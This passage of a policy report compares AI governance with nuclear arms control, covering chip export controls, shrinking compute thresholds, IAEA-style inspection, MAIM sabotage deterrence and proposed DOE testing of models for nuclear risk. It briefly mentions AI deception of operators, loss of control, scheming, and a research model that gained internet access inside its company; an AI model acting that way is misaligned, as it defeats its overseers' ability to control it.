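Chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods in that fewer companies supply them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording its owners in a registry and sending auditors to check a random sample.

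Hatz cites two weaknesses of chip controls that even their supporters acknowledge. Chips are not radioactive, so a smuggled shipment is harder to detect. Once a developer has trained a model, someone who steals or downloads it can run it on far fewer chips than the training took. Chips also have many more legitimate buyers than plutonium, so a regulator would have to sort through a huge number of harmless sales.

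The weapons laboratories would have only a small part in controlling AI chips. Customs officers, chip engineers and the Commerce Department, which administers chip export controls, would do most of the work. Sandia's experience with seals and tags that reveal tampering might help auditors check that nobody has swapped a registered chip for another.

### How long does a computing threshold last?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country might need to make one bomb. Some specialists think a skilled designer would need less, but the figure is based on physics and has stayed the same for decades.

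The best-known threshold for AI is 10^26 computing operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report a training run. The computing needed to reach a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods and better data. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold (Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*). If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

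*t* = 12 ÷ log₁₀(*r*) months

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today. It includes an older estimate of about threefold, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time to fall tenfold | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end) | 40 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
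| 10 times (best guess) | 12 months | 10^24 |
| 50 times (high end) | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

By Ho's best guess, a developer a year from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 10^25, and would not have to report it. To keep covering models that capable, a government would have to lower its reporting threshold to 10^25 operations after one year and 10^24 after two. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so within two years the rule would cover training runs a twentieth of that size. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell at the same rate, it would drop from 8 kilograms today to 80 grams in two years, and inspectors would have to track amounts that they now treat as measurement error.

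The price of chips for the same computing power also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a tenfold fall in operations each year, that would cut the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $6 million in two years. At the older threefold rate, the run would still cost about $66 million. A criminal group might be able to pay $6 million but probably not $66 million, so it matters a great deal for policy which rate is right.

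Ho found published estimates ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also arrives at a median of about ten, but describes its method as quite unreliable. MIRI, a nonprofit that opposes the race to superintelligence, gives a higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few unusually inefficient models accounted for most of the result.

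Some of the measured progress may also depend on having many chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more computing in larger training runs. In one comparison Ho describes, a newer design needed about a sixth of the computing of an older one in a tiny run, and a twenty-sixth in a run 30 times as large. If this pattern holds, limits on chips would also slow the fall in computing needs. However, the evidence comes from small experiments, and the researchers had to extrapolate far beyond them to the size of real models.

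Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less optimistic about such limits. He listed 36 improvements used in two leading models and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. Researchers could have developed half of them with eight advanced chips. But Barnett gave every improvement equal weight, and the most valuable ones may be in the other half.

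Belfield instead expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it always covers the few largest training runs. That would give officials early warning of abilities nobody has seen before, but it would not keep last year's dangerous ability from spreading. Controls on plutonium have lasted for generations, while chip controls could delay that spread by one to several years, long enough to prepare a vaccine or fix vulnerable software.

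### Would inspectors have anything to count?

The IAEA was founded in 1957. A country with a full safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and the agency's inspectors check the declaration. If their findings do not match it, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

Proposals for a similar AI body date back to at least 2023, when OpenAI suggested one and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he liked the idea but that only member states could create it (TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*). In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland called for an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance, and Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland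 propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported a similar appeal the same month. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the agency that inspects chemical weapons, cited the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents.

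In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) makes a practical case for inspecting AI laboratories. He argues that the IAEA works inside nuclear plants, while the UN has nobody who can examine these laboratories' work. British and American government institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and he asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance.

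Companies have so far shown their AI models mainly to friendly governments. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why rivals would be less willing to allow inspections. Countries could accept nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries. An inspector who examined an AI model closely enough to verify its military uses might learn military and commercial secrets, including how the model works and what data it was trained on. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) similarly calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count and cap.

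This objection is strong against inspecting models but weaker against inspecting hardware. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. According to another study that Hatz cites, AI verification is about as manageable as past nuclear verification, provided it concentrates on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

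The weapons laboratories could help most with verification, because they have worked on how to check a claim without exposing secrets. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured plutonium in a closed container but displayed only whether it met agreed criteria. The Russians could learn that the plutonium was weapons-grade without seeing measurements that might reveal a design. Inspectors at a data center would need something similar for software. Neutron counters would be useless for this, so the laboratories would have to develop new tools with chip engineers.

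Nuclear inspectors depend on governments to let them in. In RIA Novosti's *Рафаэль Гросси* (2026), an interview published in July, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said that his inspectors had not yet returned to the Iranian sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, although the agency was formally entitled to access. The agency knew how much uranium had been there before the war and had seen no large movements in satellite pictures since. Grossi thought the uranium was probably still there but could not confirm it. An AI agency would face the same difficulty if a government closed its data centers to inspectors, and software is much easier to move than uranium.

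Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easy to recognize than limit AI itself. They point to rockets, which the superpowers at first deployed in much the same way for war and space travel. By the 1970s the superpowers kept missiles in remote underground silos and launched satellites from above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart. Leading countries and companies could agree to run military AI on separate hardware or give it a detectable watermark. The weapons laboratories might help design such markers for the systems they work on. But a marker identifies only systems a government admits are military, so a government that wanted to cheat could use an ordinary commercial model.

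### What would countries get for giving something up?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognizes five countries as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members commit to pursuing negotiations on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

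In Belfield's version for AI, the reward would be access to the most advanced chips, which a country could import only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Hatz describes a related plan called "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and deny chips to countries that stayed out.

Chips might give suppliers more lasting influence than nuclear technology did. A country that leaves the NPT can keep its trained engineers and perhaps its reactors for decades. A country that left a chip agreement would keep its chips too, but they would fall behind within a few years, and the country would need the suppliers for new ones.

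It is harder to decide what members would give up. Most countries can do without nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, but the same AI model might design medicines, write software and help plan an attack, so giving up the dangerous version could mean giving up the useful one. A country might also refuse the bargain and download a free open-weight model, even if it was somewhat less capable.

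The two leading countries would also have to want the arrangement. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. The NPT's critics complain that it divides the world into haves and have-nots, and an AI treaty could do the same.

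That division already exists to some extent. In 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model, and two weeks later it let about a hundred American institutions use it. Accascina reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. For countries in that position, even an unequal treaty might be an improvement if it guaranteed access.

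Diplomats would negotiate such a treaty. The weapons laboratories could advise them on which AI abilities would help a country build a bomb, and so which models countries should not share under the treaty, but the laboratories have no special knowledge of what India or Brazil would accept in exchange.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear deterrence is often called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Each side keeps enough weapons safe, mostly on submarines, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither would gain by striking first. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a country would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival getting close to superintelligence, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage both sides from racing.

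Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, emphasize that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD) because a government attacks before its rival has the dangerous technology, rather than in retaliation. The attack can work even if nobody learns who was responsible. A government would start with mild interference and become more aggressive if the rival continued. The clearest trigger would be a large group of AI systems designing their own successors without human researchers. They want governments to discuss limits on such activities in advance and eventually to verify compliance. They argue that governments will be tempted to attack with or without agreed limits, so it is safer to have them.

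Critics have raised several objections:

- **The rival may be hard to observe.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that spies who count chips and data centers could miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost relatively little. Spies could also mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a race to superintelligence, and their government might attack it for no reason.
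- **The threat may not deter.** Researchers at RAND point out that a country that stops its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending against sabotage would still cost the country time and money.
- **Retaliation may not hurt enough.** Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to damage the leader's.
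- **Better defenses could make it more dangerous.** If AI projects became very resistant to hacking, governments would have only missiles left to threaten them with, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). It concludes that deterrence might slow AI but would not stop it permanently.

The falling cost of computing adds to these difficulties. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, such plans assume there is some level of progress that governments can detect and interrupt in time. A project that needs a vast data center is easy to find and damage. If the computing needed for the same ability fell to a tenth of its previous level each year, saboteurs would soon have to search many more places.

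James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, questions the fear behind MAIM. He doubts that even a very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, because it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and keep its command systems off any network. If Fearon is right, a rival's superintelligence is less of an emergency than Hendrycks and his colleagues assume. But Mueller notes that leaders act on what they believe, so a frightened government might attack even if the danger were imaginary.

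Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which is a discouraging precedent. The strikes of June 2025 badly damaged the sites but left inspectors unable to track the uranium. The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) refers to two recent wars between the United States and Iran in which uranium enrichment was a central issue. An attack on a Chinese data center could similarly delay a project and make later work harder to monitor, and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

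RAND researchers have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against whatever a rival develops. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Resilience seems safer because the United States can pursue it without correctly judging China's progress. It also protects models from theft, whereas MAIM works best if data centers stay easy to attack.

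The weapons laboratories have long assessed foreign nuclear programs, and that experience would be useful for MAIM, which depends on judging a rival's progress. But their analysts would need colleagues who understand AI research, because a rival could develop a new algorithm without buying special equipment that would reveal it. Intelligence agencies and the military would carry out any sabotage.

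### Is product safety a better model?

Many of AI's likely harms look more like those of cars or medicines than those of bombs. The European Union took this view in its AI Act, which borrows from product safety law. A company has to manage the risks of what it sells, and a regulator can check its work. Unlike a treaty, this kind of law doesn't need a rival power's agreement, which is a large practical advantage.

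Nuclear power also offers lessons of this kind, and Hatz finds that the scholars who study them are fairly optimistic. Operators must show in advance that the risk of an accident is below a set limit, report near misses, and carry insurance. The insurance rules make the operator responsible for damage even when a supplier's faulty part caused it, but often cap what the operator has to pay. An AI regulator could adopt any of these rules without treating chatbots as weapons.

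The usual weakness of product safety regulation is that regulators learn from accidents. This works for faulty brakes, because each crash does limited harm and investigators can study it before the next one, but not for AI if the first serious accident is an epidemic. Product rules also apply only within the jurisdiction that sets them, although companies elsewhere must follow European rules to sell in Europe.

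Several proposals that invoke the IAEA are closer to product safety. Norway and Finland want companies to test models before deployment, accept independent audits and help report serious incidents. None of these measures requires inspectors to count anything. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He proposes an international standards body modeled on those for global finance, which agree on common rules that national regulators put into effect. Most of its standards would have nothing to do with the weapons laboratories, but it would need their help to write a test for nuclear weapons knowledge.

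## Should the laboratories decide whether an AI model is safe to release?

The laboratories should test AI models for nuclear risks, but somebody else should decide what to do about the results. Nobody in the federal government currently has that job. Some companies submit models for testing voluntarily, but no federal law requires testing before release. Two bills in Congress would make DOE testing compulsory, but neither would clearly let DOE stop the release of a model that did badly.

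### A test that no model can fail

The broader bill is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced that September. It would apply to anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. DOE would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, if DOE asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights.

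DOE would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers use of the model as a weapon by terrorists or foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the model's operators, and loss of control. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets, subjects on which weapons scientists have no special expertise. The definition of loss of control includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so it would technically cover a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200. The bill does not mention the national laboratories, though DOE would presumably use them.

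A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, either by selling access or by publishing the weights. It would also face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release. DOE would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and a developer that had cooperated could then release the model despite those risks. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes Hawley as saying that the tests would keep Congress and the public better informed, which fits this reading.

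In practice, DOE might still hold up a release. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define participation, so an official could keep requesting data and treat the developer as noncompliant until the data arrived. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme for a similar reason, and notes that it provides no new funding. DOE could also gain formal powers later. Within 360 days, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and the program would have to develop options for managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization.

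The bill has two gaps that matter more than its vague wording. First, DOE could not lower the 10^26 threshold without a new act of Congress, so models as capable as today's covered ones would fall outside the program as developers need less computing to build them. Second, the ban applies only to release outside the company, so it would not have helped with the OpenAI research model that gained internet access in September 2026 while still inside the company.

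### A narrower bill for nuclear risks

The ATOMIC Act, or *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (H.R. 9965, July 27, 2026), fits the laboratories' expertise much better. The U.S. House bill would direct NNSA, through the energy secretary, to set up a program for nuclear-related risks only. Its sponsors are Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

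The ATOMIC Act would cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). These developers would have to give the national laboratories secure access to their models and enough technical information to evaluate them. DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually throughout the seven-year program.

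Deseret News (2026) describes the threshold differently, as $2 billion or a very large amount of computing. It also quotes the bill's definition of advanced AI as 10^26 operations "per second", which is probably a slip for the total used in training. A company that spread 10^26 operations over 100 days would need only about 10^19 per second, so a threshold of 10^26 per second would be nearly nine million times higher and would cover nobody.

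The laboratories would test for "AI nuclear incidents". As Deseret News lists them, these are:

- giving help that someone could use to acquire a nuclear weapon or nuclear material illegally;
- producing Restricted Data;
- losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
- letting a terrorist group or foreign adversary get into such a system or interfere with it;
- scheming that involves weapons, material, facilities or stockpiles.

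Weapons scientists can judge the first two better than anyone else. The others depend partly on how a power plant or a military command has connected the model to its equipment, so testing the model alone would miss some of the danger.

In their announcement, the sponsors mention neither a penalty nor a power to stop a release. Jacobs calls the measures "common-sense guardrails", but Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the bill is "not putting guardrails on it" and that Congress would discuss guardrails later. Caprio's description seems more accurate, since the announced program consists of tests, plans and reports.

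Caprio also argued that testing the largest developers would in effect test the smaller ones, because many of them train their models on answers from the larger companies' models. This is only partly right, because a model trained this way can inherit the original's knowledge without its safeguards, and its developer can train it further on specialized material. A small company might therefore release a model more dangerous than the one it copied, and the bill would not require the company to submit anything.

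### What companies submit now

Current testing depends on agreements that a company can decline to sign. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST reports that the newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow evaluations before and after release and support "voluntary product improvements". A company could therefore see a worrying result and still release the model.

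The White House's framework is separate and mainly concerns hacking. Under Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". A model that was unusually good at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and the public release may come later. The order bars using this framework to create a mandatory license.

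Only participating companies can read the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish them. Semafor compares this unfavorably with drug approvals and car safety tests, whose methods are public, but adds that officials may have good reason to hide what they learn about offensive hacking. That justifies keeping some results secret, but not hiding how long a test lasts or what happens when a model does badly.

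On September 29, 2026, six companies also signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called this "self-policing". According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed at a meeting in early December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, so the auditor will work for the company it audits.

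| | S. 2938 | ATOMIC Act | CAISI agreements | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits models | Developers using over 10^26 operations | Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in five years | Companies that agree | Companies that agree |
| Main subject of tests | Weapons, infrastructure, loss of control, civil liberties, jobs | Nuclear-related risks | National security risks | Hacking |
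| Penalty for refusing | At least $1 million a day | None announced | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | Only if the developer does not cooperate | None announced | None | None |
| Status, December 2026 | Senate committee | House committee | In use | In use, but unpublished |

Neither bill appears to have advanced since its introduction. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Senate bill since it was introduced and referred to the Commerce Committee on the same day. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

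### What the laboratories would bring

The case for letting the laboratories decide is strongest on nuclear weapons. Their scientists have the clearances to compare a model's answers with classified information, and computers on which they can legally do so. A regulator without cleared staff would have to accept or reject an assessment without being able to read it.

The laboratories also don't sell AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by developers or by evaluators they choose. NNSA's work on Claude and CAISI's evaluations are exceptions, but the claim describes most of what the public can see. A government-funded laboratory has less reason to please a developer than a consultant hoping for another contract does.

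The weapons laboratories also have the advantage of stability, having kept specialists on the same problems for decades. CAISI, by contrast, has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian account of Associated Press reporting. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

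DOE may already have a legal way to stop a model. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask a judge to prevent someone from disclosing Restricted Data, as it did with the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. If NNSA found that a model reliably gave users a workable warhead design, the Justice Department could seek a similar order against its developer. No court has decided how the law applies to a chatbot's answers, so it is unclear whether a judge would grant the order. A public lawsuit would also reveal which model could provide the design.

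### Why testing is easier than deciding

Deciding whether to release a model requires information that weapons scientists do not have. Suppose a laboratory finds that a new model raises a certain group's chance of building a crude nuclear device from 1% to 2%. If a free open-weight model already raises the chance to 1.9%, blocking the new one would remove only a tenth of the added risk. Officials would also have to estimate how many such groups exist, whether the developer's protections would stop them, and what hospitals or software companies would lose by waiting.

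The laboratories can measure the first of these quantities and help with some of the rest, but they have no special way to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the ordinary benefits of a product. The physicists who advised on using the atomic bomb in 1945 admitted to a similar limit but still made a recommendation. The governments that sent experts to Geneva in 1958 were more careful. They asked the experts how to detect nuclear tests, but not whether to ban them.

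### A partner and a customer

DOE also promotes and uses AI. The weapons laboratories use OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer, and NNSA has used AI to help develop a vehicle called Aires Tide. The largest commitment is the Genesis Mission. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported in July that the White House planned to put $5 billion into it across several agencies, and that DOE had selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions. In December 2025 DOE announced agreements to work on the mission with 24 organizations, including all five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI.

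An energy secretary who needs the companies' best models for a favorite program would be reluctant to announce that one of those models was dangerous. The scientists testing a model might be reluctant too if they used it every day.

The laboratories also have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate risk, because alarming results help justify funding for a bigger testing program. Los Alamos's newsletter has already made a ten-person biology experiment sound more worrying than it was. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, since a laboratory could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while going easy on a particular partner.

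The simplest remedy would be to separate the people who test models from those who buy them or run joint projects with their makers. DOE could give the testers their own budget and managers, and bar them from going directly to work for a company whose models they had evaluated. The department's predecessor tried a similar separation with nuclear power.

### The commission that promoted and policed reactors

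The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to protect the public from the plants' hazards, two jobs that were hard to combine. The Commission also kept making nuclear weapons and running the laboratories.

The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group led by the utility Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers thought there was too little evidence that it could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a conditional construction permit anyway and at first kept the advisers' report secret. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

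In 1961 the commission stopped having its regulatory staff report to the general manager who ran its promotional programs. But the regulatory and promotional staff still answered to the same five commissioners, and the problems continued. In the mid-1960s an internal study found that the worst possible reactor accident could be much deadlier than an earlier estimate had suggested. The commission did not release the study until 1973.

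The most relevant episode for the laboratories concerned emergency cooling. If a reactor loses its normal cooling water, a backup system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests at the Idaho laboratory in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. At hearings that began in 1972, scientists from Idaho and Oak Ridge testified about their doubts, and some complained that managers had discouraged them from speaking openly. The commission tightened its rules at the end of 1973.

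Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave reactor licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The weapons work, the promotional programs and the laboratories went to an agency that became part of DOE in 1977. So Congress deliberately left the laboratories outside the body that decides whether a reactor is safe.

Even a separate regulator took time to become independent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power persisted at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When announcing the ATOMIC Act, Jacobs cited Three Mile Island as the kind of incident the bill should prevent, but the accident happened four years after nuclear regulation was separated from promotion.

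### Does the parallel hold?

The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission holds only in part. Nuclear power companies depended on the commission for permits, research and, until 1964, fuel, which the commission owned. If the technology had failed, the commission would have lost much of its purpose. AI companies would thrive without DOE, which is one customer among many. S. 2938 and the ATOMIC Act would also give DOE much less power than the commission had, because neither sets up licensing. A tester with no say over release has less to gain by being lenient, although it can still suppress a result.

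The pressures inside DOE are similar, however. Its leaders have tied a major scientific program to the success of AI, and its secretary would receive both the test results and the progress reports from Genesis. In the 1970s, laboratory scientists often found the problem, but the officials above them who wanted reactors built were the source of the trouble. A DOE testing office would have the same weakness if it needed the secretary's approval to send its findings to Congress.

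The experience of 1961 suggests that separate offices under one boss are not enough when that boss wants the technology to succeed. Requiring the testers' findings to go to Congress unedited would be a stronger protection. The laboratory directors' yearly warhead assessments already go to the President unedited.

### A secret verdict

If DOE could block a model because of a classified test, the developer might never learn exactly why, which would keep its engineers from checking the test for mistakes or fixing the problem. The Senate bill would give the developer a formal report, but a report on warhead design would leave out the most useful details, and outsiders would know even less.

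Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, so each large developer could have two or three engineers with Q clearances who read the full findings and tell colleagues what to change without explaining the physics. NNSA already did something similar when it helped Anthropic build the nuclear classifier. A cleared panel from outside DOE could hear appeals.

The government could publish a short statement on each model, giving the date of the test, whether the testers had a version without protections, and whether the model gave substantial help beyond the open literature. If the model did give such help, the government could delay the statement until the developer had fixed the problem, to avoid advertising a dangerous model.

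Moving the tests to another agency would not necessarily make them more open. In June 2026 the White House restricted what CAISI could publish about models, a decision that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* criticizes. CAISI still releases guidance on methods, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring uplift. Publishing test methods without any results is better than nothing, but users learn little from it about any particular model.

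### Too few of the right people

Only a few people at the weapons laboratories know enough about weapon design to recognize a dangerous answer from an AI model, and they also have warheads to maintain.

CAISI's figures give a rough idea of the work involved. It completed more than 40 evaluations between its first company agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. If every evaluation needed a 30-day nuclear test, the laboratories would be testing about two models at any time. With six specialists on each, that would take a dozen people full time. The figure of six is a guess, and automated tests could reduce the number of specialists needed.

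The Senate bill would make the shortage worse by adding labor markets and civil liberties to the list without providing any money. Congress could limit the laboratories to nuclear questions and charge developers for the tests. The NRC already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. But an agency can start to see the companies that pay it as clients, so the fee income should not depend on how many models pass.

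### Bringing companies closer to the secrets

Closer ties could also endanger both sides' secrets. Under S. 2938, DOE could demand the weights, code and training data of every leading American model. A spy who got into that collection would gain more than by stealing from any single company. The laboratories' secrets would be at risk too, because more AI engineers would work near weapons information, and a model installed on a classified network might have hidden flaws that its developer had missed.

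Developers have had trouble containing their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The laboratories can reduce these risks by testing one copy of a model at a time on an isolated computer, away from the machines that hold warhead designs, and destroying the copy afterward. They rarely need the training data or source code to find out what a model will tell a user, so DOE should have to justify asking for them. A dishonest employee would still be a danger, but these measures limit how much one person could take.

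### A power that a president could misuse

Political pressure may be a bigger problem than any of these. If it had been able to block releases, the Trump administration could have threatened Anthropic's whole business during their dispute over military uses of Claude. The laboratories would struggle to resist such pressure, because NNSA grades the contractors that run them and decides whether to keep them. Advisers whose opinions become unwelcome can also lose their security clearances, as Oppenheimer did.

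The best protection is to make any block on a model's release short and hard to extend. To delay a release for more than a few weeks, the government might have to put its reasons in writing, with a classified annex if necessary, and persuade a judge with access to the evidence. This would occasionally allow the release of a dangerous model, but it would make it much harder to use a secret test as a pretext for punishing a company.

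### Who should decide instead?

CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it shares several of DOE's weaknesses. Its parent agency has also joined the Genesis Mission, with projects in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The center's staff have had to report informally to the White House (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Some observers quoted in that story think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. They may be right, but it would not make the center's verdicts more independent.

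Other proposals leave DOE out. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Politico describes it, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. This power would also apply after release, when many problems first appear. Homeland Security would still need the weapons laboratories to tell it whether a model's answer to a nuclear question was correct.

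A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would instead require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Private auditors could examine a company's security or its tests for hacking, but without access to Restricted Data they could do little to assess risks related to warhead design.

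The NRC's relationship with the laboratories is a better model. The NRC pays Sandia and others to study reactor accidents, but its own commissioners decide whether to license a plant. Congress could set up a similar small board for AI, outside DOE and Commerce, with security-cleared staff and members on fixed terms. NNSA and the laboratories would test models for nuclear risks, CAISI or private evaluators would cover other risks, and the board would decide whether to seek a delay in a model's release. Fixed terms offer only limited protection from dismissal, since Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 before his term ended.

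A new board would take years to build and might duplicate work that CAISI already does. In the meantime, Congress could pass a law similar to the ATOMIC Act, with a deadline for each test and a requirement to send Congress the unedited findings. That would at least replace the testing mandate that NNSA lost in June 2026. Neither the law nor a board would stop anyone from downloading a capable model released in another country.

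The next Congress may prefer a different agency. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate from January, though they think the shape of AI legislation is still unclear. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that received S. 2938, could become its chair. Under her plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write safety standards and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. The plan's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and loss of control, but not nuclear weapons.
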